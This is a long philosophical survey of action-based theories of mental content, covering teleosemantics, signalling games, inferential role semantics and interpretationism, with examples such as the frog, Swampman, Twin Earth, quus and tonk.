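Philosophers have argued over the details of teleosemantics mainly by discussing a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's field of view, its visual system goes into a certain state, and this state makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The thing is often a fly, which the frog eats. The state might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Suppose someone rolls a dark pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it. The frog has made a mistake if its state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". If the frog snaps at an edible beetle, it has made a mistake only if the state means "fly".

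The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine what the frog's detector represents. Suppose that every fly where the frog lives is a small, dark, moving thing, and that nothing else there is. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe the detector's function either way. A further problem remains even if the two do not always occur together. The detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which let the frogs catch them, which fed the frogs, which helped them to have offspring. Selection favoured the detector for this whole chain of effects, and the history of selection does not determine which link is the content.

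Millikan decides what the frog's state means by looking at its consumer, the mechanism that fires the tongue. That mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and it succeeded in the past because what the tongue caught was food. A nutritious beetle would have served as well as a fly, and a pellet would have been no use, however small and dark. So the state means that there is frog food at that place and time. Light does not feed a frog, so the same reasoning explains why the state is about something in the world rather than the light reaching the frog's eye.

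Background conditions cause some trouble here, as they did for success semantics. Frogs that caught flies also needed oxygen and gravity. Several of Millikan's interpreters answer that only conditions specific to the state belong in its content, and there is just as much oxygen around when the frog is not in that state. Dangers are a harder case. An infected fly could have made the frog ill, and a nearby crow could have eaten the frog. The philosopher Karen Neander objected that on Millikan's theory the state should therefore mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", and so on for every other danger. Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of producing states with such a specific content only if something reaching the eye carried that much information, and that nothing does. This reply seems weak because, if infected flies are rare, a small dark moving shape is nearly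 as good a sign of healthy food as it is of food.

Neander's own theory starts from the producer. A visual system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents the thing it is supposed to respond to. Selection can only have favoured sensitivities that ancestral frogs had. Their eyes were sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value or to whether something was a fly. The frog's state therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving. To avoid concluding that the state represents light, Neander adds that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. On this view, the frog is no longer mistaken about the pellet. Frogs can still make mistakes, though, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, snaps at an experimenter's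 hand or at its own limbs.

Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Neander's theory implies that the state means "red". Millikan accepts the result for her own theory, and points out that a representation can be about properties that do not cause it. If it could not, it is hard to see how a tortoise could represent anything as food, since being nutritious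 is invisible.

The dispute is partly about what we want content for. Neander wants to explain how animals see, and scientists who study vision generally hold that the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper about it. For that purpose, "small, dark and moving" seems the better description. Carolyn Price, whose theory resembles Millikan's, wants content to make sense of behaviour, and avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But Neander's theory covers only sensory representations. Nora's belief is about water and not just a sloshing sound, so explaining its content requires something more. Neander's theory is also only loosely action-based, because what the frog does with its state matters only in explaining why selection favoured the visual system.

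Others think the frog's state has no single correct content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Bergman has recently compared this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and argued that it need not extend to human beliefs.

### A creature with no history

If functions come from history, something without a history has no functions. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that forms when particles happen to collide in the right way. Swampman would behave just as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But because Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, Millikan's theory implies that his apparent thoughts are about nothing, and that none of them is true or false. Many people find this incredible, especially if Swampman is conscious. If it seems to him that there is something red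 in front of him, he would appear to be representing something.

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is natural but mistaken. Someone in 1700 could easily have imagined water that was not made of H2O, but such water is impossible, because water is H2O. They think content also has a hidden nature, which is historical. Papineau accepts that Swampman might have thoughts, but says this doesn't matter because his theory is about what content is in the actual world. Papineau's reply concedes a lot, because if something else could make Swampman's thoughts meaningful, the same thing might make ours meaningful too.

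Another reply is to shorten the history that a function requires. Several versions of teleosemantics allow functions to come from individual learning, and Shea's allows them to come from what a mechanism has already contributed to its owner's survival. Suppose Swampman is thirsty, reaches for a glass and drinks, and this makes him more likely to reach for one next time. The state that guided his hand has begun to acquire a function through feedback. This makes the result less strange, since he could come to have thoughts without an evolutionary history, but he would still start out with none.

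Nanay removes history from the account entirely. He holds that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman has representations from the start. Other philosophers have strongly criticised this view of functions. The view also seems to bring back a problem with success semantics. Information about many conditions would be useful to an animal, and we can no longer choose between them by asking which one explains why the mechanism is there.

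In *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation*, Rosenberg and Anderson (2004) propose that a token represents a thing if the agent standardly uses the token to guide its actions with respect to that thing. Their theory requires neither selection nor a benefit to fitness. They describe a computer that reads a string of characters on its disk to find out which printer to use. Even if the string came from a random number generator and was right by coincidence, it would guide the computer to the printer and so represent it. They count a representation as in error when an action would fail because the thing lacks a property that the representation attributes to it.

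That definition of error assumes that we already know which property the representation attributes. Rosenberg and Anderson intend their theory to identify that property, but the theory depends on what an action is directed at, which they explain partly by the agent's reasons for acting. They say that the idea of a reason for acting is closely tied to making rational sense of behaviour, but take no position on what standards we should use to do so. Their theory therefore relies heavily on interpretation to determine content.

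Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, keeps the idea of selection but does not limit it to biology. He holds that a symbol means whatever someone or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this account, although a map and a town each carry information about the other, only the map is about the other, because the mapmaker adjusted it to fit the town. Demski acknowledges that lies are a difficulty for the account, since a liar chooses words for their effect on the listener rather than their accuracy.

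### Signalling games

So far, we have had to look at the past of beavers or frogs to find out what a signal means. A simple mathematical model of producers and consumers lets us state everything relevant exactly. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) traces this model to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis began with cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code in the American Revolution, in which one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant that they were coming by sea.

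In Lewis's game, a sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each gets a payoff that depends on the act and the state. In the simplest version there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Both players gain if the receiver does act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2, and otherwise neither gains.

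Two arrangements work perfectly. The sender can use the first signal for state 1 and the second for state 2, or swap them, as long as the receiver interprets the signals the same way. Each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing alone. Nothing about the signals favours either arrangement, just as two lanterns are no more suited to the sea than one. Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew a lot about each other, but the philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that evolution and simple kinds of learning can lead to the same arrangements. However, if one state is much more likely than the other, populations often end up ignoring signals and always doing the act that suits the likelier state.

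### Information about states and acts

Skyrms also proposed a way to measure the content of a signal. For each state of the world, we compare how probable the state is given the signal with how probable it was anyway, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. The content of the signal is the list of these numbers, one for each state. A signal also changes the probabilities of the receiver's acts, so we can make the same kind of list for them.

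Suppose there are two equally likely states. Given signal *m*, the probability of state 1 is 0.9. The receiver has two possible acts, and does act 1 with probability 0.6 given *m* and 0.5 overall.

| | Probability overall | Probability given *m* | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| State 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.32 |
| Act 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Act 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.32 |

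To get one figure for the states, we weight each state's log ratio by that state's probability given *m* and add the results, which gives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. The same calculation for the acts gives 0.6 × 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.32, or about 0.03 bits. For comparison, a signal that identified which of the two states obtained with certainty would carry one bit about states.

The signal is therefore good evidence about the world but hardly influences the receiver. Its strength as evidence depends on how common the states are and on the sender's rule for choosing signals, while its influence depends on how the receiver responds. A lookout's signals can be reliable even if the people below almost entirely ignore them, so sender-side and receiver-side content can differ.

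To connect acts with states, an action-based theorist needs the payoffs as well as the second figure. That figure measures only how much *m* affects which act the receiver does, not which state the act suits. If the receiver did act 1 whenever *m* arrived and act 2 otherwise, the signal would carry a full bit about acts, even if act 1 were disastrous in state 1. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao 2017) makes a similar point about information about states, which stays the same even if the receiver always does the worst possible thing.

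### How a signal can be false

These measures also imply that a signal can never be false. In the example, the sender sends *m* in state 2 one time in ten. This is unlucky for anyone who relies on *m*, but the signal isn't false, because its content is only that state 1 has become more likely and state 2 less likely, which is correct. Skyrms allows a signal to have more definite content when it reduces the probability of some states to zero. But for *m* to reduce the probability of state 2 to zero, the sender must never send it in state 2, so again it is never false. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that, for this kind of reason, Skyrms's account cannot accommodate misrepresentation, and that a theory of content must include more than the information a signal actually carries.

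Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation when it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain. This definition is too broad. Suppose there are three equally likely states and a sender uses one signal for both of the first two. When the sender uses it in state 1, it raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half, so it counts as misinformation. Shea and colleagues point out that the sender may only be withholding information, and that the receiver can do well by choosing an act that suits both states.

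Their alternative, functional content, applies the main idea of teleosemantics to signalling games. A signal has functional content only if a selection process keeps the players at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to that signal than to some other signal. Each player's baseline is the average payoff they would get if the receiver ignored all signals and chose the best single act. A state gets a weight if the receiver's response to the signal gives both players more than their baselines in that state. The weight depends on how probable the state is given the signal and on how far the payoff exceeds the baseline, using the smaller gain if the two players gain by different amounts. The functional content is the set of these weights, scaled to add up to one.

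In the example with *m*, suppose each player gets 1 when the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. When *m* arrives, the receiver's act matches the state 58 per cent of the time, but always doing act 1 would match it 90 per cent of the time. The receiver could do better by changing, so the players are not at an equilibrium. On this account, *m* therefore has no functional content, even though it carries half a bit of information about the world.

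Now suppose the receiver always does act 1 on getting *m* and act 2 on getting the other signal, and the sender is wrong one time in ten, only because of fog. Neither the sender nor the receiver can improve on this. Act 1 does better than the baseline of 0.5 in state 1 but not in state 2. The functional content of *m* is therefore just that state 1 obtains, although the probability of state 1 given *m* is still 0.9. If fog leads the sender to send *m* in state 2, the signal is false.

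Shea and colleagues give an example of deception. Males of high and low quality can send a signal that lowers their fitness, and lowers it more for low-quality males. Females gain by mating with high-quality males and lose by mating with the others. At one equilibrium, all the high-quality males and some of the low-quality ones send the signal, and females accept half of the males that send it. A male that sends the signal is then equally likely to be of either quality, so the signal doesn't rule out either one. But both sexes do better than their baseline only when the male is of high quality, so the signal's functional content is that he is of high quality. When a low-quality male sends it, the signal is false. He has deceived the female if she accepts him, but has only tried to if she refuses.

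The definition has some awkward results. In another of their examples there are three equally likely states but only two signals, so the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2. The receiver's response pays both players 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Only state 1 pays more than the baseline of 4, so the signal means that state 1 obtains. But the sender also sends it whenever state 2 obtains, so the signal seems to be false half the times it occurs, even though the players have identical interests and are doing as well as two signals allow. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the content would be "state 1 or state 2", with almost all the weight on state 1, and the signal would never be false. Such a small change in payoff should not turn a false signal into a true one.

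Shea and colleagues acknowledge other problems. In some games with costly signals, both players are worse off at equilibrium than they would be without signalling, so no signal has functional content. Shea and colleagues do not claim to have captured the meaning of human language and thought, and suggest that functional content may be only a precursor of it. The players' interests can also diverge so far that the sender gains in only one of the states in which a signal occurs, and the receiver gains only in another. One can then record a separate content for each player, but Shea and colleagues have no settled view on whether the signal also has a content that both players share.

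## Inferential role: meaning set by what follows from a thought

Inferential role semantics, which many philosophers call conceptual role semantics, bases a thought's content on its whole pattern of connections, or inferential role. A splash does little more than make nearby beavers dive, but Nora's belief that there is water in her flask can combine with any number of her other beliefs. It might lead her to conclude that she doesn't need to stop at the stream, or that the friend who promised to fill the flask kept his word.

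The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic version of this account. Sellars distinguished transitions from perception to thought, from one thought to another, and from thought to action. The concept of water can figure in all three. Nora sees a clear liquid run out of a rock and thinks it is water. From the thought that there is water in her flask, she infers the flask is not empty and may crack if the night is cold enough. When she is thirsty, the same thought leads her to unscrew the cap.

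The theory differs from simpler accounts of how a state connects with the world because it includes the transitions between thoughts. A thermostat responds reliably to cold but has no concept of cold. According to Sellars and his followers, having the concept of red also requires knowing, for example, that whatever is red has a colour and is not blue. Inferences can also distinguish concepts of the same thing. Someone might accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does, although they are the same substance.

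Some of a thought's effects are irrelevant to its content. Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares inferential role to the culinary role of herring. The culinary role covers how people cook and eat herring, but not whether herring amuse penguins. Similarly, if thinking about water gives Nora a headache, the headache is not part of the thought's inferential role. The role includes the effects that matter to inference, decision and the like, and the theorist has to describe them without mentioning what any thought means.

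Logical words show how such a description might go. The University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* include a paper in which the philosopher Gilbert Harman defines "and" by its role in reasoning. A concept C means "and" if it combines two thoughts, P and Q, into a third, C(P, Q), such that P and Q together immediately imply C(P, Q), and C(P, Q) immediately implies each of them. For Harman, an implication is immediate for someone if, roughly, when they accept the premises and consider the conclusion, they are strongly disposed to accept it or give up a premise. Similarly, a concept N means "not" if N(P) is obviously inconsistent with P, anything else obviously inconsistent with P immediately implies N(P), and anything obviously inconsistent with N(P) immediately implies P.

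Harman assigns roles to concepts rather than to whole beliefs. Most possible beliefs never occur to anyone, and he doubts, for example, that the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has any regular use. On his account, that belief has content because its concepts have uses elsewhere.

Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explained what his moves and transitions are. Sellars's scheme also leaves open how far a role extends beyond the thinker's body, and whether it consists of the transitions people are disposed to make or the ones they ought to make. Later versions of the theory differ on both points.

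### Twin Earth

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Nora has a twin there who is her physical duplicate, if we ignore the water in their bodies. Both say "There is water in my flask", draw the same conclusions and reach for their flasks. But most philosophers agree with Putnam that Nora's word "water" refers to H2O and her twin's to XYZ. If someone secretly filled both flasks with XYZ, Nora's belief would be false and her twin's would be true. What goes on inside their heads is the same, so it cannot by itself determine the truth conditions of their beliefs.

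Block accepts this and divides meaning into two factors. One is the role a thought plays between sensory stimulation and bodily movement. The other is the thought's relation to things in the outside world, which determines what it refers to. Block leaves open how to explain reference, but allows that a causal theory might do it.

Block argues that the inner factor is the one that explains behaviour. Suppose his trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool and he thinks that water puts out fires. His twin has the corresponding thought about XYZ. Each jumps into his pool, and it would be odd to give different psychological explanations of the two jumps. Block also imagines a tour bus with passengers from both planets who have no relevant differences in their genes or in what has affected their senses. If the two groups had psychologically different attitudes to water, a psychologist would have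 to attribute the difference to something that had made no difference to their bodies.

The inner factor also affects reference. The word "I" follows the same rule for everyone but refers to a different person for each speaker. Block thinks the inner factor, which Nora shares with her twin, similarly determines that "water" refers to H2O for someone who grew up on Earth and to XYZ for someone who grew up on Twin Earth.

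Harman's theory has only one factor, because his roles extend into the world. They include the things a person sees and handles, and even things in the past and future. Nora's concept of water is then connected with H2O and her twin's with XYZ, so the concepts have different roles. But if a traveller from Earth splashes down in a lake of XYZ and radios home that she is "surrounded by water", her perceptions and actions at that moment involve XYZ, so her message would seem to be true. Putnam and Harman think it is false. Harman answers that the role of her concept depends on the substance she normally refers to. He also says that when people can't tell an elm from a beech, the role of their word "elm" includes its role in the minds of experts who can.

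Block objects that, with these additions, the outer part of Harman's roles amounts to a theory of reference. Cutting the roles off at the skin would leave Block's inner factor, and the part outside would be his second factor. If he is right, the two versions differ mainly in where they draw a line. That line still matters for an action-based account, because if the second factor is a causal theory of reference, Nora's inferences and actions explain why she drinks, but what makes her belief true or false depends largely on causes.

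Jerry Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". Taking away a belief's relation to the world might leave nothing that counts as meaning, just as taking the colour away from redness does not leave a colourless redness. Block replies that this is a dispute about words, since he only needs to claim that the inner factor helps to determine meaning. Renne Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, repeats a different objection. If the causal and inferential factors always agree, one of them is redundant, and if they disagree, something else must determine which of them fixes reference. This objection works against theories on which either factor can fix what a thought refers to, but it does not seem to work against Block's version, where role and surroundings do different jobs and reference depends on both.

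### Plus and quus

A role could include either the inferences people are disposed to make or the ones they ought to make. The choice between them became pressing in 1982, when Saul Kripke published a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He presented its argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. The argument is about how a person's past use of a word could settle what she means by it.

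Suppose Nora has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, sets out as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If Nora meant quus, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done so far fits both plus and quus, and she had never told herself before that 68 plus 57 is 125. The number 57 is only an example, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, there will always be numbers larger than any a given person has dealt with. If she says that she was following a general rule, such as counting two heaps together, the sceptic can suggest an equally odd meaning for "counting".

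The obvious reply is that Nora would have answered 125 if someone had asked her last year. On this view, called dispositionalism, what she means depends on what she is disposed to say as well as on what she has said. Kripke raised three difficulties for it. First, Nora is disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry a digit in long sums, and her dispositions determine which function she means, then she is correctly computing some strange function when she forgets, not making a mistake. Second, her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stress that she may have no disposition to say anything in such cases, so the problem is not one of finding out what she would say. Third, what she means is supposed to determine what she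 should answer, but a disposition determines what she would answer.

A dispositionalist can try to handle mistakes by counting only what Nora would say in suitable conditions, such as when she is rested and has time to check her work. Like Whyte's normal conditions for desires, these must not simply be defined as the conditions in which she gets the right answer. It is hard to specify them any other way, because some people would repeat the same mistake however carefully they checked.

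The dispositionalist can point out that adding even very long numbers consists of small steps. Nora is disposed to add any two digits, carry where necessary and move one column to the left, and she needs no other kind of step however long the numbers are. Appealing to these dispositions seems better than asking what she would do with an enormous brain and endless time, since that question may have no definite answer. But the sceptic can still ask why dying in the middle of a sum counts as an interruption of her procedure and not as part of it.

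Some philosophers answer the third difficulty by denying that what people mean determines, by itself, what they ought to do. If Nora means addition, 125 is the correct answer, but whether she ought to give it depends on whether she wants to be correct. This seems right, but the dispositionalist must still explain how a correct answer can differ from the one she is disposed to give, which is the problem of mistakes again. Guardo (2023) thinks dispositionalism would fail even if it overcame all three difficulties, but describes it as very popular and names John Heil, C. B. Martin and Jared Warren among its defenders.

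### Brandom on commitments

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*, defines an inferential role by the inferences that are proper, whether or not anyone makes them. He starts from conversation, where to assert something is to undertake a commitment that others may challenge. When Nora says that there is water in the flask, Ben may ask how she knows, and she can answer that she filled it at the spring. Her claim also commits her to the flask's not being empty, even if she never thinks of that, and she is no longer entitled to say that it is dry. If Ben accepts her word, he can repeat the claim to someone else and refer any challenge back to her. People in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game. The content of Nora's claim depends on what would entitle her to it and on what it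 commits her to or rules out.

This allows for mistakes. If Nora means addition by "plus", she is committed to 125 even when she is tired and inclined to say 115, and Ben may correct her.

But the account has to explain where the standards come from. If an inference is proper just because the community is disposed to accept it, Kripke's problem returns, since a community's dispositions are also finite and all its members can make the same mistake. Brandom therefore does not try to reduce propriety to dispositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories like his usually take some notion of what one ought to do as basic, though they may add that social practices create the particular standards. A philosopher who started by asking how a pattern of neural firing could be about a flask may feel that this assumes something just as puzzling. Brandom's emphasis on assertion also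 leaves it unclear what to say about infants and beavers. For some purposes that emphasis is an advantage. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies his account to language models partly because it doesn't require settling whether they have minds.

### Tonk

If inferences are enough to give a word its meaning, it seems that we could invent a meaningful word just by choosing some rules for it. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior tried this with a connective he called "tonk". It has two rules:

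From p, infer "p tonk q".

From "p tonk q", infer q.

The first rule resembles one for "or", and the second resembles one for "and". Together they allow any statement to be inferred from any other. Suppose Nora accepts that there is water in the flask. The first rule lets her infer "There is water in the flask tonk the flask is empty", and the second then lets her infer that the flask is empty. One conclusion drawn from this is that we must understand a word before we can judge which inferences it supports. If so, those inferences cannot be what gives the word its meaning.

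Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that only some rules give a word a meaning. The rules for a new word must be conservative, meaning that they don't let us derive any statement in the old vocabulary that did not already follow without them. "And" passes this test because, once we have joined two statements with it, its rules let us recover only those two statements. "Tonk" fails because its rules let us derive any statement from any other.

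Belnap's restriction works well for logical words but looks too strict for others. Suppose people who lack the concept of magnetism learn to call a stone magnetic if it attracts nails, and to expect a magnetic stone to move a compass needle. They can now predict from how the nails behave that the needle will move, a prediction they could not make before, even though they already had the words to describe both events. The new rules are therefore not conservative, but "magnetic" is still a good word.

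Some objectionable words are not conservative either. The philosopher Michael Dummett gave the example of "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. People who used it inferred that any German was a Boche and that any Boche was cruel. These rules are bad because they let people infer cruelty from nationality, but the word still has a meaning, unlike "tonk".

Timothy Williamson used this example to argue against inferential role semantics. Most people who understand "Boche" would never make these inferences, he argued, so understanding a word cannot be a matter of being prepared to make them. Brandom can naturally reply that understanding the word means knowing what people commit themselves to by using it, which someone can know while refusing to use it. This reply is harder to give for someone like Block, who defines a person's meanings by the causal roles of symbols in that person's own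 head. He would have to say that a reader's thoughts about what other people infer can give her own symbol the right role.

### Whether two people can share a concept

As a chemist, Ben would infer that the flask contains a polar solvent, but Nora would not. If every inference counts towards meaning, they have different concepts of water, which makes their connected concepts, such as rain and thirst, different too. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that inferential role semantics leads to holism, on which the content of one state depends on its links to many or all of the others. No two people could then share a concept, and Nora would change what she means by "water" whenever she learned something new about it.

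One way out is to count only the inferences that define a word, such as the inference from "vixen" to "fox". Since W. V. Quine argued in the 1950s that experience could lead us to revise any statement, many philosophers have doubted that a principled line separates those inferences from the rest. Block points out that drawing the line narrowly also causes trouble, because without inferences such as the one from "cat" to "can probably purr", "cat" may have the same meaning as "dog".

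Paul Boghossian has argued that every theory of meaning needs such a line. "All bachelors are unmarried men" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelors" with its synonym "unmarried men". If no statements are true in this way, he argues, there are no facts about synonymy, and therefore no facts about meaning either. This argument shows at most that some words have synonyms. It does not provide a list of the inferences that define "water", and a causal theorist has less need of such a list, since they can say that Nora and Ben share a concept because both of their concepts connect with the same liquid.

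Block prefers to give up the idea that two people either mean the same thing or do not. He suggests that similarity of meaning comes in degrees and along several dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Nora's and Ben's concepts of water would then be similar enough for them to understand each other. This is an attractive way to describe people who agree on almost everything about water.

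Fodor and Lepore answered that similarity of meaning presupposes identity of meaning, which it was meant to replace. To find out how similar the two roles are, we would count the inferences Nora and Ben share. Both infer that the flask contains something drinkable, but this is the same inference only if they share the concept "drinkable", and on the holist's view they do not. If their concepts of drinkability are only similar, we have to compare those in turn, and so on through the whole network.

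Perceptions and actions might provide the fixed points this comparison needs, since we can describe what affects Nora's eyes or how her hand moves without saying what she means. Yet people can share concepts despite large differences in perception, as in Fodor's example of a blind person who has the concept of water. Fodor thinks blind and sighted people share this concept because both are connected with water itself. Block largely agrees, and adds that a two-factor theory can say the same. That is a reasonable defence of his theory as a whole, but it relies on reference to explain what Nora and Ben have in common. Their inferential roles then explain how each of them thinks about water, but do much less to explain how they can agree that there is some in the flask.

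### How roles combine

People can understand sentences they have never met. Anyone who understands "Nora trusts Ben" can normally also understand "Ben trusts Nora". The usual explanation is that a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Fodor and Lepore argued that a sentence's inferential role does not depend only on the inferential roles of its words and how they are put together. Someone who accepts "Cars pollute" may conclude that the air in her street is bad, but only if she also believes that her street is full of traffic. We could not learn that she believes this from the meanings of "cars" and "pollute".

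If only defining inferences count, the problem disappears, because beliefs about traffic are not part of the definition of either word. But this again requires the disputed distinction between defining inferences and others. Harman's claim that roles belong to concepts suggests a different answer, that a thought's role consists of what it would lead to when combined with each possible set of further beliefs. "Cars pollute" would lead to the conclusion about the street when combined with a belief about traffic, even for someone who lives on an island without cars, so her actual beliefs do not affect its role. To complete this answer, a theorist would have to show that the roles of words determine all these conditional connections. That is easy for "and", whose role Harman can state in a line, but nobody has done it for "pollute".

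### Mental models

Pesonen accepts that people's concepts vary and argues that this is a problem only if content must consist of definite reference and truth conditions. Psychologists find that concepts differ between novices and experts, and even within one person across situations. Shared bodies, surroundings, goals and customs keep concepts similar enough for most purposes. Pesonen therefore proposes understanding mental representation by analogy with scientific models.

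The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall. They leave out almost everything about real animals and are literally false of them, but biologists can use them to reason about what would happen if prey became scarce. On the inferentialist view that Pesonen adopts from the philosophy of science, a model represents a system insofar as it lets its users draw predictive, explanatory or other useful inferences about it. The model is judged by whether it is adequate for a purpose. Nora's mental model of the trail might likewise leave out most of the bends and still be good enough to get her to the hut before dark.

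Scientists can declare which animals their equations are about, but Nora cannot declare what her own mental models are about without already having thoughts about the trail. Pesonen answers that people acquire and select mental models through learning, so that a model comes to represent the task it helps them deal with. This brings the account close to teleosemantics, with learning in place of natural selection.

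The proposal suits rough working knowledge better than it suits beliefs that are either true or false. A false belief can be useful, which is also a problem for success semantics. For example, Nora may set off in good time because she overestimates the distance to the hut. To call her estimate false, we need to know what distance it represents, and we can't work that out from the fact that the estimate is adequate for getting her there.

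## Interpretationism: meaning as the best account of behaviour

Interpretationism is the last of the four main action-based theories. It grew partly out of problems with behaviourism, a simpler view which holds that having a belief is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a well-known account of this kind in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*. For Ryle, having a belief consists in being prone to do an open-ended range of things, much as Peirce had identified a belief with a habit. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so without hesitation, object if anyone denies it and draw conclusions from it. She will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. Ryle rejected the idea that her belief is a hidden item inside her that produces this behaviour.

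In the 1950s the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that a belief doesn't lead to any particular behaviour by itself. A skater who thinks the ice is thin will stay near the bank if she wants to live, but head for the middle if she wants to drown. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market-place as a penance. If Johnson had waited there for a shower he could see coming, nobody could have told he expected rain without knowing he wanted to get wet.

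Chisholm considered a man who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. A behaviourist might say that meeting her would satisfy him and failing to meet her would surprise him. But the man might meet his aunt and take her for a stranger, or meet a stranger and take her for his aunt. To describe what would surprise him, the behaviourist has to mention the man's other beliefs, which leads back to the circle that Whyte tried to break.

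In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that a mind might never show itself in behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves never to wince or groan, though they calmly report pain if asked. He then imagined descendants who do not even admit to knowing what pain is. A behaviourist can reply that these people would groan if they stopped wanting to hide their pain, but this reply mentions a desire, so Geach's objection applies. Putnam's argument works better for pain than for belief, because people who hid all their beliefs would still have to act on some of them, such as their beliefs about who was watching.

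### Interpreting everything at once

Interpretationists accept that no single belief leads to a particular behaviour by itself. They therefore consider everything an agent does or would do, and look for a whole set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of it. They connect these beliefs and desires to behaviour by assuming that the agent is rational, so that she will mostly do what is sensible given what she believes and wants. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett all developed this idea, but they disagreed about what makes one interpretation better than another.

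Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. He held that the best interpretation assigns meanings, beliefs and desires together, so that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this requirement the principle of charity. It allows for mistakes, but only if most of the speaker's beliefs are true. If Nora's flask contains lamp oil, the best interpretation still attributes to her a belief about water, because that explains why she took the flask to a spring and why she spits out the first mouthful.

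The interpreter has to start from something that does not presuppose what the speaker means. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Davidson's later method starts from the speaker's preferences about which sentences should be true. The interpreter first uses the pattern of these preferences to identify an expression that means "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then uses decision theory, the mathematical theory of how beliefs and desires combine in choices, to work out which sentences the speaker thinks are true. Charity only then helps to determine what the sentences mean.

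In a 1974 paper, Lewis posed the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts alone. The best interpretation was the one that best satisfied two principles. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his behaviour, and they should be the ones he ought to have, given his experience. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this paper misled many readers about Lewis's theory. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires were physical states inside people that cause their behaviour. A state counts as a certain belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes in members of Karl's kind. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool even if the best interpretation of his own behaviour would not include that belief, because he is in a state that plays that belief's role in other people.

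Lewis's theory also covers someone who is completely paralysed, because her pain is the same kind of state that makes other people groan, even though it causes no behaviour in her. The theory is harder to apply to a whole species of super-spartans, since no typical member would groan either. Lewis also counted possible creatures with similar anatomy, so he could appeal to those, but then whether super-spartans are in pain according to his theory depends on which possible creatures are similar enough.

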